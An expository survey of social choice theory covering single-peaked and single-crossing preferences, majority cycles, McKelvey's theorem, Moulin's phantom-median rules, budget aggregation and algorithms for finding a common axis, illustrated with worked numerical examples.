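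Suppose everyone pays tax at the same rate t, and the proceeds, after running costs, go back to people in equal shares of s(t). Someone who earns y ends up with (1 − t)y + s(t). That person gains from a higher rate t′ if

s(t′) − s(t) > (t′ − t)y.

The left side is the same for everyone and the right side grows with income, so if one person prefers the higher rate, everyone poorer does too. The preference between any two rates therefore switches at most once as income rises.

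In this example, three people earn 60, 20 and 10 thousand whatever the tax rate, and care only about money. Running a tax costs 9 thousand in total. The middle columns show what each person ends up with, in thousands.

| Earnings | No tax | 20% | 40% | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 51 | 45 | 0, 20, 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 19 | 21 | 40, 0, 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 40, 20, 0 |

This profile is single-crossing, but it is not single-peaked on any axis because each rate is somebody's last choice. The middle earner ranks the low tax last because running costs use up half of what it raises.

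The majority ranks the rates 40, 0, 20, as the middle earner does. In 1991 the economist Paul Rothstein proved that the majority always shares the middle voter's ranking when preferences are single-crossing and the number of voters is odd. Suppose there are 2k + 1 voters in a single-crossing line and the middle voter prefers a to b. The voters at the two ends cannot both prefer b to a, because the preference between a and b would then switch twice along the line. So at least one end voter prefers a, and everyone between that voter and the middle must agree. Counting the middle voter, at least k + 1 voters prefer a, which is a majority. The same argument works for every pair of options, so the majority relation is the middle voter's ranking.

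With single-peaked preferences, the person in the middle can change when options are removed, as happened with Lena, Omar and Priya, but in a single-crossing line the same person is in the middle for every pair of options.

Single-peaked profiles need not be single-crossing either. Four listeners rank episodes like this:

| Listener | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 20, 10, 45 |
| 2 | 30, 20, 45, 10 |
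| 3 | 20, 30, 10, 45 |
| 4 | 20, 30, 45, 10 |

All four listeners have single-peaked preferences over length. Listeners 1 and 2 prefer 30 to 20 and the other two do not, so 1 and 2 must form one half of the line. But listeners 1 and 3 prefer 10 to 45 and the other two do not, so 1 and 3 must also form one half, which is impossible.

If every option is somebody's favourite, a single-crossing profile is also single-peaked, with the first voter's ranking as the axis. To prove this, suppose the first voter ranks three options a, b, c, while a later voter, J, ranks b below both a and c. Some voter, B, likes b best. The first voter and J both prefer a to b and B does not, so B cannot stand between them and must come after J. But the first voter and B both prefer b to c, while J, who stands between them, prefers c to b. The preference between b and c would then switch twice, which single-crossing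 does not allow. The proof does not apply to the tax example because 20% is nobody's favourite.

Preferences based on distance along a line are both single-peaked and single-crossing. However, some profiles meet both conditions even though no placement of voters and options on a line can explain them. Elkind and colleagues give an example with three voters and six options.

### Options on a tree or a circle

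Suppose a district must put a hospital in one of four villages. Roads run from the central village, X, to A, B and C, and no other roads connect them. The villages and roads form a tree, a network with exactly one route between any two points. Preferences are single-peaked on a tree if they are single-peaked along every route through it.

Gabrielle Demange proved in 1982 that an odd number of voters with such preferences always have a Condorcet winner. One can find it by starting at any option and moving to a neighbouring option whenever it beats the current one. The walk can't go straight back along a road, because a majority prefers the end it has just reached, and a tree has no loops, so the walk must stop at an option c that beats all its neighbours. If d is an option further away and x is the first option after c on the route to d, a majority prefers c to x. Anyone in that majority who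 preferred d to c would have a valley at x, which these preferences rule out, so the whole majority prefers c to d as well.

The guarantee covers the winner but not the rest of the ranking. Suppose three people all rank X first, and rank the other three villages A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, respectively. X wins, but the other three form a cycle, so if X has no suitable site, there is no Condorcet winner among those left. Demange showed that a line is the only tree that guarantees a transitive majority relation.

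In exchange, trees allow many more rankings than a line does. If four options are each linked only to a central one, a person may rank the five in any order that puts the centre first or second. That allows 48 rankings, compared with 16 on a line.

Whether the tree connects options or voters makes a difference. If it connects voters, and the order of each pair of options changes across only one link, then when the number of voters is odd, at least one voter's ranking still matches the majority's.

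Preferences that are single-peaked on a circle offer no such protection. Preferences meet this condition if, for each person, we can cut the circle at some point so that their preferences are single-peaked on the resulting line. The cut can be in a different place for each person. The hours of the day form such a circle. We can also join the two ends of a road to make a circle, which can then represent the preferences of residents when some want a school nearby and others want it far away.

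The preferences behind Condorcet's cycle are single-peaked on a circle. If 10, 30 and 60 minutes are placed around it, Iris, Jon and Kim each rank them by starting at their favourite and going round in the same direction. Elkind and colleagues report that any pattern of pairwise majority wins and losses can arise from such preferences, so the condition does not restrict the majority relation.

### What singles out the single-peaked rankings

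Many lists of permitted rankings prevent cycles, and some are longer than the single-peaked one. The longest lists contain 9 rankings for four options, 20 for five and 45 for six, compared with 8, 16 and 32 single-peaked rankings on a fixed axis. Puppe (2017), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, asks what sets the single-peaked rankings apart from all the others. The answer is a theorem about lists that meet four conditions:

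- Any odd number of voters who choose rankings from the list have a transitive majority relation.
- Every option comes first in at least one ranking.
- The list includes two rankings that are exact opposites.
- One can get from any ranking on the list to any other by swapping two adjacent options at a time, without ever leaving the list.

Every ranking on such a list is single-peaked on the same axis, which is the order given by either of the two opposite rankings. If adding any other ranking would make cycles possible, the list consists of all 2^(m−1) rankings that are single-peaked on that axis.

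The proof starts with any three options, labelled x, y and z in the order they appear in one of the opposite rankings. The other ranking reverses them, so the list allows both xyz and zyx. In a series of single swaps from xyz to zyx, the first swap must give yxz or xzy. The list cannot allow both, because yxz, xzy and zyx together form a cycle. If it allows xzy, the series must run xyz, xzy, zxy, zyx, and any ranking with y first would complete a cycle. But some allowed ranking must put y first, so the first swap must give yxz instead. The series then runs xyz, yxz, yzx, zyx, and any ranking with y last would complete a cycle. The middle option of every triple is therefore never last. The same axis determines the middle option each time, so the mismatch between Ana and Theo cannot occur.

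None of the conditions is redundant. Without the first, the list could include every possible ranking. For the others, Puppe gives lists of rankings of four options that prevent cycles but are not single-peaked:

| Condition the list fails | Permitted rankings |
|---|---|
| Two exact opposites | abcd, bacd, bcad, bcda, bdca, cbad, cbda, dbca |
| Connected by single swaps | abcd, abdc, bacd, badc, cdab, cdba, dcab, dcba |
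| Every option first somewhere | abcd, abdc, bacd, badc, bdac, bdca, dbac, dbca, dcba |

The second list describes two camps, one that ranks a and b above c and d and one that ranks c and d above a and b, with no rankings in between. The third list has nine rankings, one more than the single-peaked list, but none of them puts c first. By the theorem, a list that meets the first condition and the last two can be longer than the single-peaked list only if some option is never ranked first.

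Puppe calls this a conditional defence of single-peakedness. Anyone who wants to rule out cycles and finds the other conditions natural must accept single-peakedness. The single-swap condition is the most demanding, since real opinions may well form separate camps.

### In two dimensions the guarantee disappears

In a plane, even preferences based on distance do not prevent cycles, and three voters and three options are enough to produce one.

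Suppose each podcast episode has two scores, one for length and one for how technical it is. Three episodes are at A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4). Maya, Noor and Sam each prefer episodes closer to their own ideal point.

| Listener | Ideal point | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4.1 | A, B, C |
| Noor | (4, 3) | 5 | 3 | 4.1 | B, C, A |
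| Sam | (0, 3) | 3 | 5 | 1 | C, A, B |

This is Condorcet's cycle again, although each listener's preferences are single-peaked along every straight line in the plane.

Adding more episodes would not help, because every point in the plane loses to some other point. The three ideal points form a triangle. If an episode does not lie on the line through Maya's and Noor's points, moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both points, so Maya and Noor, who are a majority, would vote for the move. The same holds for the other two pairs. No point lies on all three lines, so some majority would always vote for a change.

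Looser definitions of single-peakedness in several dimensions restrict preferences even less. Elkind and colleagues consider one that forbids a voter from ranking an option below two others only when it lies between them on every axis. With two axes, every profile of up to four options satisfies this definition, and with three axes, every profile of up to 16 does.

In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when a plane has a Condorcet winner. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, states the result for an odd number of voters who prefer points closer to their ideal. If no two voters have the same ideal point, a point is a Condorcet winner exactly when it is one voter's ideal and the other voters can be paired so that the two ideals in each pair lie on a straight line through it, on opposite sides. The two ideals can be at different distances from the winning point.

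The symmetry is enough because any move away from the centre takes at least one member of each pair further from their ideal. Those members and the voter at the centre vote against the move, and together they form a majority.

A small shift in one voter's ideal can break this symmetry. Suppose five voters have ideals at (0, 0), (−2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −1). The centre, (0, 0), beats every other point. If the third voter's ideal moves to (1, 0.1), the second and third voters' ideals no longer lie on a line through the centre, and there is no Condorcet winner.

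### What McKelvey's theorem implies about actual votes

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when voters prefer points closer to their own ideal and no point in the plane is unbeaten, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, so all points belong to one cycle. His 1979 paper extended the result to much more general preferences.

With Maya, Noor and Sam, three votes can make everybody worse off:

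| Vote | Current episode | Proposal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | Maya, Sam |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | Noor, Sam |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (5, 0) | Maya, Noor |

The first episode is 2.2 units from each listener's ideal. The last is 4.0 from Maya's, 3.2 from Noor's and 5.8 from Sam's.

Miller explains the general result using median lines, which have no more than half of the ideal points on either side. A proposal wins a majority if it moves an option straight across a median line and stops just short of the option's mirror image. When Plott's symmetry fails, the median lines do not all meet at one point, and from any starting point at least one such move leads further from the centre. Repeated moves can lead as far out as desired. From far enough out, any chosen target closer to the centre wins a direct vote.

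Whatever the group chooses, some majority would therefore prefer something else. It also follows that a person who controls the agenda can get any result, but only under strong assumptions. That person must know everyone's preferences and control which proposals come up and when voting stops, and the others must always vote for the closer option without looking ahead.

The plan in the example fails if Sam looks ahead. Sam and Maya would vote against (0, 4) in the second vote, which keeps (0, 1) in place, and would also defeat (5, 0) in the third. If anyone else may make a proposal after the third vote, all three listeners will support a return to (2, 2).

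McKelvey's theorem does not imply that the outcome will wander across the plane, or that every outcome is equally likely. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, and a single majority vote can move the outcome further from its centre by at most twice its radius.

For Maya, Noor and Sam, r is about 1.05, so one vote can move the outcome at most 2.1 units further out. In the example with five voters, shifting one ideal by 0.1 removes the Condorcet winner but creates a yolk with a radius of at most 0.1. Starting from the yolk's centre, the group would need at least 50 votes to move 10 units away. A small break in the symmetry can therefore remove the Condorcet winner while only slightly changing the range of outcomes that the group can reach in a few votes.

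Miller notes that actual political decisions seem quite stable and predictable, and discusses two explanations. One is that competition and foresight keep outcomes near the centre. An option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. McKelvey showed in 1986 that all uncovered options lie within 4r of the yolk's centre, where r is the yolk's radius. According to Miller, theoretical models of electoral competition, strategic voting and coalition-building predict outcomes in this uncovered set, and various experiments and empirical studies also suggest that outcomes fall there.

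The other explanation is that rules limit which proposals people can make. If Maya, Noor and Sam vote on length and technicality separately, the median on each scale wins, which gives (1, 3). No proposal that changes only length or only technicality can beat it. But Maya and Noor both prefer (2, 2), so (1, 3) is stable only while the rules forbid proposals that change both at once.

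## Rules under which nobody gains by misreporting, from 1973

Besides the cycle, Iris, Jon and Kim's knockout vote has the weakness that Iris can gain by misreporting her preferences. When the vote starts with 10 against 30 minutes and everyone votes honestly, 60 wins, which is Iris's last choice. But if Iris votes for 30 in the first round, even though she prefers 10, her vote and Jon's are enough for 30 to win the round, and 30 then beats 60. Iris gets her second choice instead of her last.

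Under a strategyproof rule, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that hardly any rule is strategyproof if people may have any preferences, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published a matching result in 1975. In *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*, Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2024) state the theorem as follows. If more than two options can win and every ranking is possible, a strategyproof rule must be dictatorial, meaning that one fixed person always gets the option they like best among those that can win.

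One way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is to allow only two possible winners. Majority voting between two fixed options is strategyproof, because a vote for the option you like less can only help it, but the group is stuck with those two even if everyone prefers a third. Another way is to use rules under which finding a useful lie takes too much computation. A third is to restrict the possible preferences, which can allow more than two possible winners and leave no useful lie to find. Like Arrow's theorem, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about rules that must work for every profile, so it does not apply when everyone's preferences are single-peaked on a known axis.

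### Averaging invites exaggeration

Suppose three people must decide what percentage of a budget to spend on parks. Their peaks are 30, 40 and 50, and the result is the mean of their reports. If everyone is honest, the result is 40. But the first person can report 0, which moves the mean to 30, that person's peak. The person who wants 50 can respond by reporting 100, which moves the mean to 46.7, and the person in the middle must then report 20 to bring it back to 40. Now nobody can gain by changing their report, but all three reports are false.

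If the result is the median of the reports, the first person cannot gain by misreporting. Any report from 0 to 40 leaves the median at 40, and any report above 40 moves it further above 30.

To prove this in general for an odd number of people, let m be the median when everyone is honest, and consider someone whose peak is to the left of m. Any report at or to the left of m leaves the median unchanged. A report to the right of m either leaves the median unchanged or moves it right. If it moves right, m lies between the person's peak and the new result, so the person prefers m. The same argument with left and right swapped applies to people whose peaks are to the right of m, and anyone whose peak is m already has their favourite.

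Groups cannot gain by lying together either. The median moves to the right only if at least one person whose peak is at or to the left of m reports a peak to the right of it, and that person ends up worse off.

### Moulin's theorem

Other rules are strategyproof too, such as choosing the leftmost peak. The economist Hervé Moulin worked out what these rules have in common. His theorem also involves anonymity and efficiency. A rule is anonymous if the result depends on the reports but not on who made them, and efficient if it never chooses an option when there is another that everyone prefers. With single-peaked preferences, the efficient results are those from the leftmost peak to the rightmost.

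Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that a rule for n people with single-peaked preferences is strategyproof, anonymous and efficient exactly when it has the form

f(p₁, …, pₙ) = median(p₁, …, pₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁).

The p's are the reported peaks. The α's are phantoms, extra peaks that the rule's designer fixes before anyone reports. Phantoms can be anywhere on the axis, including its ends, and several can share a position. The list has 2n − 1 numbers, so it always has a middle one, whether n is odd or even.

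With peaks at 30, 40 and 50, there are two phantoms, and their positions decide which compromise the group reaches:

| Phantoms | Numbers in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 30, 40, 50 | 30, the leftmost peak |
| 0 and 100 | 0, 30, 40, 50, 100 | 40, the median peak |
| 100 and 100 | 30, 40, 50, 100, 100 | 50, the rightmost peak |
| 45 and 45 | 30, 40, 45, 45, 50 | 45, nobody's peak |

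Putting j phantoms at the right end and the rest at the left end selects the (j + 1)th peak from the left. If the number of people is odd, splitting the phantoms equally between the two ends selects the median peak, which is also the majority winner.

Putting all the phantoms at one point, as in the last row, protects a status quo. The group stays at that point unless everyone wants to move in the same direction, and then it moves only as far as the nearest peak. Economists call this a target rule. It has an advantage over the median when some people don't care about the outcome at all. Suppose two such people join the three with peaks at 30, 40 and 50. If both report 50 as a favour to a friend, the median rises from 40 to 50, and neither of them is worse off. Under a target rule, an extra report can move the result only towards the target, which helps nobody whose peak the rule already took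 into account. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (2026) adds completely indifferent people to the model and characterises target rules with a default.

### Why the peaks are enough

Every rule of Moulin's form is strategyproof. When all the reports except one are fixed, those reports and the phantoms make 2n − 2 numbers, and the middle two are the ends of a range. The result is the median of those two ends and the remaining person's report, so this person can get any point in the range and nothing outside it. An honest report gives them the best of these points, which is their peak if it lies in the range and otherwise the end nearer to it.

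A strategyproof rule must give each person their favourite among the results they could bring about, given the other reports. If those results form an unbroken stretch of the axis, the person's peak alone determines that favourite. How they compare options on opposite sides of the peak makes no difference, so the rule needs only people's peaks.

People's peaks may not be enough information if there is a gap between the options that can win. For example, if only 10 and 60 minutes can win, a listener whose peak is 30 might prefer either. Moulin assumed that people report only their peaks. Weymark (2011) shows in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that a strategyproof rule depends only on the peaks exactly when the options that can win form an unbroken stretch. Efficient rules always meet this condition, because any option must win when it is everyone's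 peak.

Weymark also derives Moulin's formula by adding the requirements one at a time. Strategyproofness, together with an unbroken stretch of possible results, gives

f(p₁, …, pₙ) = min over all groups S of max{a_S, pᵢ for each i in S}.

This formula has one fixed number a_S for every group S of voters, including the empty group and the full one. The number a_S is the result when everyone in S reports the left end of the axis and everyone else reports the right end. For ten voters there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such numbers, and the designer can use them to give some voters more influence than others.

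Anonymity removes this freedom, since a_S can then depend only on the size of S. That leaves n + 1 numbers, 11 for ten people, and the formula becomes the median of the peaks and n + 1 phantoms. There are more phantoms than people, so if all the phantoms are at 40, the result is 40 whatever anyone reports. Efficiency rules this out because it requires at least one phantom at each end of the axis. Those two phantoms cancel out in the median, leaving Moulin's n − 1.

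All three requirements are necessary. Dictatorship is strategyproof and efficient but not anonymous. A rule that always picks the same outcome is strategyproof and anonymous but not efficient. Taking the mean of the reported peaks is anonymous and efficient but not strategyproof.

### Evenly spaced phantoms and proportional shares

Suppose three people choose a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of a budget that goes to the first of two projects. Their peaks are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The median is 0.2 and the mean is 0.4. Adding phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3 gives 0.1, 0.2, 1/3, 2/3 and 0.9, so the median becomes 1/3.

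Averaging would give the same result if everyone exaggerated. The two people with low peaks would report 0 and the third would report 1, which makes the mean 1/3. The first two would still like a lower result and the third a higher one, but none of them could exaggerate any further. In general, if k of n people want more than the final result and report 1, while the rest want less and report 0, the mean is k/n, and the evenly spaced phantoms are at these fractions. With the phantoms, the group therefore gets the same result from honest reports as it would from averaging exaggerated ones.

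*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) studies this rule because it is fair to minorities. In the paper's example, 100 voters want the whole budget spent on one project and 99 want it all spent on another. The median gives everything to the first project. With evenly spaced phantoms, the first project gets 100/199, or about 50.3%, which matches its share of the voters. Freeman and colleagues call a rule proportional if it divides the budget by share of voters whenever each voter wants all the money to go to a single project.

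They prove that, for two projects, this is the only proportional rule that is also strategyproof, anonymous and continuous (small changes in the reports never make the result jump). Suppose k people report 1 and the other n − k report 0. In Moulin's formula, the ordered list has n − k zeros, then the n − 1 phantoms, then k ones, so the median is the k-th phantom, αₖ. Proportionality requires the result to be k/n, so αₖ = k/n for every k, which fixes all the phantoms.

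In *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion without assuming anonymity or continuity, by requiring proportionality for electorates of every size. They also show that if each peak is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, no other strategyproof rule has a lower expected total of squared distances from the peaks. The mean minimises that total when reports are honest, but it can give voters a reason to misreport.

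The rule's result is always within 1/4 of the mean. If the result is x, at most a fraction x of the people have peaks above it. Even if those peaks are all at 1 and everyone else's are at x, the mean exceeds x by at most x(1 − x), which is never more than 1/4. The same limit applies when the mean is below the result. Two people at 0.5 and two at 1 reach the limit, with a result of 0.5 and a mean of 0.75. The ordinary median can be almost 1/2 away from the mean, as when just over half the people report 0 and the rest report 1. Freeman and colleagues cite a proof by Caragiannis and co-authors that no other placement of phantoms has a smaller worst-case distance from the mean.

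The rule needs a meaningful numerical scale. If the same three people described every share by its square, their peaks would become 0.01, 0.04 and 0.81. The result would again be 1/3, but this would now be the square of the chosen share, which is about 0.58. The ordinary median would still choose the second person's peak, because it depends only on the order of the options.

### Narrower and wider sets of preferences

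A strategyproof rule stays strategyproof if fewer preferences are possible, because the restriction gives nobody a new reason to lie. Some rules that were open to manipulation may become strategyproof. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that this happens when everyone always prefers the option closer to their peak.

Suppose a clinic can be built anywhere along a 100-kilometre road except in a lake between kilometres 40 and 60. Three residents have their peaks at 30, 45 and 70. The median, 45, is in the lake, so the planner puts the clinic on the nearer shore, at 40. If preferences are only required to be single-peaked, the middle resident might prefer 60 to 40, and could get it by reporting 60. But if preferences depend only on distance from the peak, that resident prefers 40 and has no reason to lie. Massó and Moreno de Barreda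 prove that, for such distance-based preferences, every strategyproof rule is one of the rules from Weymark's min–max formula, possibly with jumps like the one over the lake.

Far fewer rules prevent people from gaining by misreporting when preferences are single-dipped. Suppose two residents must agree where to put a polluting factory on a road from 0 to 10, and the rule picks the median of their two reported favourites and a phantom at 5. If one resident's favourite is 0 and the other's is 10, honest reports put the factory at 5. But if the first resident lives near 5, that is one of the worst places for them, and they could move the factory to 10 by reporting 10 instead.

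*Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare, 2026) explains that no compromise of this sort can work. If every single-dipped preference is possible and a strategyproof rule always respects a unanimous favourite, only the two ends of the axis can win. If the rule is also anonymous, it chooses between them by a threshold, such as picking the right end when at least five of nine residents prefer it.

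Basu Mallik and colleagues then let the group choose a set of options, such as a shortlist of sites. They require every site on the list to be somebody's favourite, so the list can contain the left end, the right end or both. An anonymous, strategyproof rule now has two thresholds. With thresholds of four and six, for example, the left end wins if fewer than four residents prefer the right end, the right end wins if at least six do, and both go on the list if four or five do.

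A facility such as a dog park can divide opinion, since dog owners may want it nearby while their neighbours want it far away. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues note that if anyone may have either single-peaked or single-dipped preferences, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility returns. But if the planner knows which kind each person has, non-dictatorial strategyproof rules exist, and all of them work in two steps. The planner first uses the peaks of the people with single-peaked preferences to select one or two sites. If there are two, no other site that can win may lie between them, and the planner then chooses one, taking account of the sites that people with single-dipped preferences like least.

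### Truthfulness as a test for single-peakedness

Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, start from certain simple rules and ask what preferences must be like for those rules to be strategyproof. The rules apply to options on a tree, such as the villages A, B and C, which all connect to the central village X. An "extreme rule" is defined by one end of the tree. It selects the point nearest to that end within the smallest connected part of the tree that contains everyone's favourites. If the end is A and people's favourites are B and C, the hospital goes to X. On a line, the two extreme rules select the leftmost and the rightmost peak.

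Bhattacharya and Pramanik assume that each option comes first in at least one permitted ranking. Under this assumption, they prove that all the extreme rules on a tree are strategyproof exactly when every permitted ranking is single-peaked on that tree.

Theo's preferences show why a valley can give someone a reason to misreport. He likes 60 minutes best and prefers 20 to 45. Suppose he and another listener, whose favourite is 45, use the leftmost-peak rule. If Theo honestly reports 60, the result is 45, but if he reports 20, the result is 20, which he prefers.

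The same trick works for any ranking that is not single-peaked on the tree. Such a ranking puts some option a above an option b, although b lies between a and the person's favourite. If the chosen end of the tree is on the far side of a from b, and everyone else reports b, then an honest report gives b, but reporting a gives a, which the person prefers.

The trick fails if the ranking is single-peaked, because a lie can change the result only by moving it further from the person's favourite along the same route, to a point the person likes less.

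### Decisions with more than one number

When a decision involves several numbers, a natural approach is to take the median of each one separately, which gave Maya, Noor and Sam the episode at (1, 3). Nobody can gain by lying alone, since a false report can only move either median further from that person's ideal. But Maya and Noor both prefer (2, 2), and they can get it by both reporting it as their ideal. Groups can therefore gain by lying together, which they can't do when the median decides a single number.

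When an odd number of people choose two numbers, taking the median of each is still efficient. If a proposal changes both numbers, each change moves away from the ideals of a majority. Any two majorities share at least one member, and that person loses on both numbers, so the proposal can't please everyone. If a proposal changes only one number, a majority loses.

This argument fails with three numbers, because three majorities need not have a member in common. Suppose three people have their ideals at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each prefers points closer to their own ideal. Taking the median of each number separately gives (0, 0, 0), which is one unit from each ideal. The point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is about 0.82 units from each, so all three people prefer it.

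In *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, Yu (2026) studies groups that must choose an interval, such as the start and end of an event. Each person has an ideal interval and prefers any change that moves one or both ends closer to their ideal times and neither end further away. Suppose three people want an event to run from 9:00 to 18:00, from 10:00 to 17:00 and from 10:00 to 18:00. A rule that takes the earliest start and the earliest end gives 9:00 to 17:00. All three might prefer an event from 10:00 to 18:00, if the first person cares more about the end and the second more about the start. Taking the median start and the median end gives that interval.

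Yu proves that, for an odd number of people, taking these two medians is the only strategyproof, anonymous and efficient rule. For an even number, no rule has all three properties. The designer has much more freedom when choosing a single point, and can put n − 1 phantoms anywhere. Requiring that no group can gain by lying together is even more restrictive, because the rule must then either fix one end of the interval in advance or respond to only one person's report, within a limited range.

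Separate medians also appear in work on training language models with people's comparisons of outputs. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method for k people may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average reward. Drawing on Moulin's result, they propose estimating how much weight each person gives to each feature and taking the median weight for each feature. They assume the system can adjust the features independently. Errors in the estimates make the method only approximately strategyproof, but the possible gain from lying shrinks as people make more comparisons.

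Budgets for three or more projects raise a different problem, because the shares must add up to 100%. If three voters each want to give everything to a different project, the median share of every project is zero, and the group spends nothing. Evenly spaced phantoms can instead allocate too much. Suppose three voters each want to split the budget equally between two of the three projects, and each leaves out a different one. The reports for each project are then 0, 1/2 and 1/2. With phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3, each project gets 1/2, so the total is 150% of the budget. According to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022), evenly spaced phantoms never allocate less than the whole budget, but with more than two projects they may allocate more.

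Freeman and colleagues solve this by moving the phantoms. In one of their rules, n + 1 phantoms are evenly spaced from 0 to x, and x rises from 0 until the medians add up to 100%. In the example, this happens at x = 1/2, when the phantoms are at 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and each project gets 1/3.

Freeman and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying, even though the reports now affect where the phantoms stop. They assume that voters judge a budget by adding up how far each project's share is from the share they wanted. The rule is also proportional, but it is not always efficient. Only one moving-phantom rule is efficient. It minimises the voters' total dissatisfaction, so it can again give the whole budget to the majority's project.

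Moulin's rules cover every possibility on a line, but moving-phantom rules leave some out when voters divide a budget. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) constructs one such rule for two voters and three projects. It is strategyproof, treats voters alike and projects alike, changes continuously with the reports and respects unanimous proposals, but no system of moving phantoms can reproduce it.

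## Finding a common order from rankings or noisy scores, from 1986

Moulin's rules assume that everyone knows the axis before anyone reports a peak. Lengths and tax rates come in a natural order, but podcast topics, songs and job applicants do not. A profile may still have a common axis that nobody has noticed. Trying every order is practical only when there are few options. If an order and its reverse count as one, ten options have 10!/2 = 1,814,400 orders, and 20 options have more than 10¹⁸.

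In a 1986 paper on stable matching, John Bartholdi and Michael Trick found a fast method for finding a common axis. They used the fact that a ranking is single-peaked on an axis exactly when, for every k, the person's k favourite options form an unbroken interval. A common axis is therefore any order that keeps each voter's k favourite options together, for every k.

### Sets that must stay together

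Suppose one voter ranks four options b, a, c, d and another ranks them c, b, d, a. Sets of one option or all four impose nothing, which leaves two sets for each voter:

- the first voter's top two, {a, b}, and top three, {a, b, c};
- the second voter's top two, {b, c}, and top three, {b, c, d}.

The voters' top two choices put b next to both a and c, so these three must appear as a, b, c or in reverse. The second voter's top three must also be together, so d has to go next to c. The only common axis is a, b, c, d, or its mirror image.

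Adding a third voter who ranks the options a, d, b, c leaves no axis that fits all three voters. This voter's top two, a and d, must be neighbours, but the other two voters' rankings require them to be at opposite ends. Checking the last places gives the same answer more quickly here, since d, a and c each come last for one voter.

Bartholdi and Trick could use an existing algorithm to find an order that keeps the options in each set together. If we write each set as a row of zeros and ones, with a column for each option, the task is to rearrange the columns so that the ones in every row are consecutive. Fulkerson and Gross had published a method for this "consecutive ones" problem in 1965. With n voters and m options, the whole test takes time proportional to nm².

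### What a PQ tree stores

In 1976, Kellogg Booth and George Lueker invented a faster way to handle such constraints. Their PQ tree stores every order that satisfies the constraints, without listing the orders one by one. The leaves of the tree are the options, and each branching point is either a P-node or a Q-node. We can put the branches of a P-node in any order, but we can only reverse the branches of a Q-node.

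The tree starts as a single P-node joined to all the options, which allows every order. Each new set changes the tree so that it allows exactly the remaining orders that keep the set's options next to each other. In the table, round brackets stand for a P-node and square brackets for a Q-node.

| Set added | Tree | Orders left |
|---|---|---|
| none | (a b c d) | 24 |
| a, b | ((a b) c d) | 12 |
| a, b, c | (((a b) c) d) | 8 |
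| b, c | ([a b c] d) | 4 |
| b, c, d | [a b c d] | 2 |
| a, d | no tree | 0 |

With m options, the tree has at most 2m − 1 points, counting the leaves, even when it represents millions of orders.

### Working inwards from the ends

Later methods build the axis directly. Doignon and Falmagne published one in 1994, and in 2008 Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk cut the running time to a constant multiple of nm, the number of entries on the ballots. The test therefore takes little longer than reading the ballots.

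Elkind and colleagues give a simplified version that fills the axis from the outside in. At each step, it finds every option that at least one voter ranks last among those not yet placed. If there are three or more, no common axis exists. If there are two, they go in the outermost free places on opposite sides. If there is one, it goes in one of those places.

The next step is to choose a side for an option x. Let l and r be the innermost options placed so far on the left and the right. Suppose some voter prefers r to x and x to l, and also prefers another unplaced option to x. Then x must go next to l, because placing it next to r would put it between two options this voter prefers to it, creating a valley. Likewise, x must go next to r if some voter prefers l to x, x to r, and another unplaced option to x. If no voter forces the choice, either side will do. If x has to go on both sides,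 or two options need the same place, there is no common axis.

In the rankings b, a, c, d and c, b, d, a, the last options are d and a, so these are the two ends of the order. The first voter prefers both a and b to c, so c cannot lie between them and must go next to d. The result is a, b, c, d again.

If the method stops without an axis, one can trace the failure to one of Ballester and Haeringer's five patterns.

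### How many axes fit one profile

If every voter ranks b and c above everything else, in either order, then b and c are neighbours on any common axis, and swapping them keeps every voter's top sets contiguous. Any larger set that all voters rank above the remaining options also occupies a single stretch of the axis, and reversing that stretch creates no valley. Doignon and Falmagne proved that such reversals produce all the common axes from any one of them.

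Each shared top set of two or more options, including the full set, therefore doubles the number of axes. Elkind and colleagues discuss an example with three voters and nine options, where the shared top sets contain two, four, seven and nine options. This gives 2⁴ = 16 axes out of 362,880 possible orders. A single voter has a shared top set of every size, so m options allow 2^(m−1) axes, the most any profile can have. A single-peaked profile has at least two axes, because the mirror image of an axis is also an axis.

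If two voters rank the options in exactly opposite orders, the only possible axes are those two rankings. Each voter's favourite is the other's last choice, and a last choice must be at an end of the axis. A voter whose peak is at one end must like the options less and less toward the other, so the axis must follow that voter's ranking or its reverse. If a large profile contains such a pair, we need only check everyone else against one of the two rankings.

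When several axes fit and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite is the same on every axis, because it is the Condorcet winner. The choice of axis does affect rules such as choosing the leftmost peak, since reversing the axis makes the leftmost peak the rightmost. If a group works out its axis from the ballots, a voter might also misreport to change the axis. Moulin's guarantee avoids this problem because the axis is fixed in advance.

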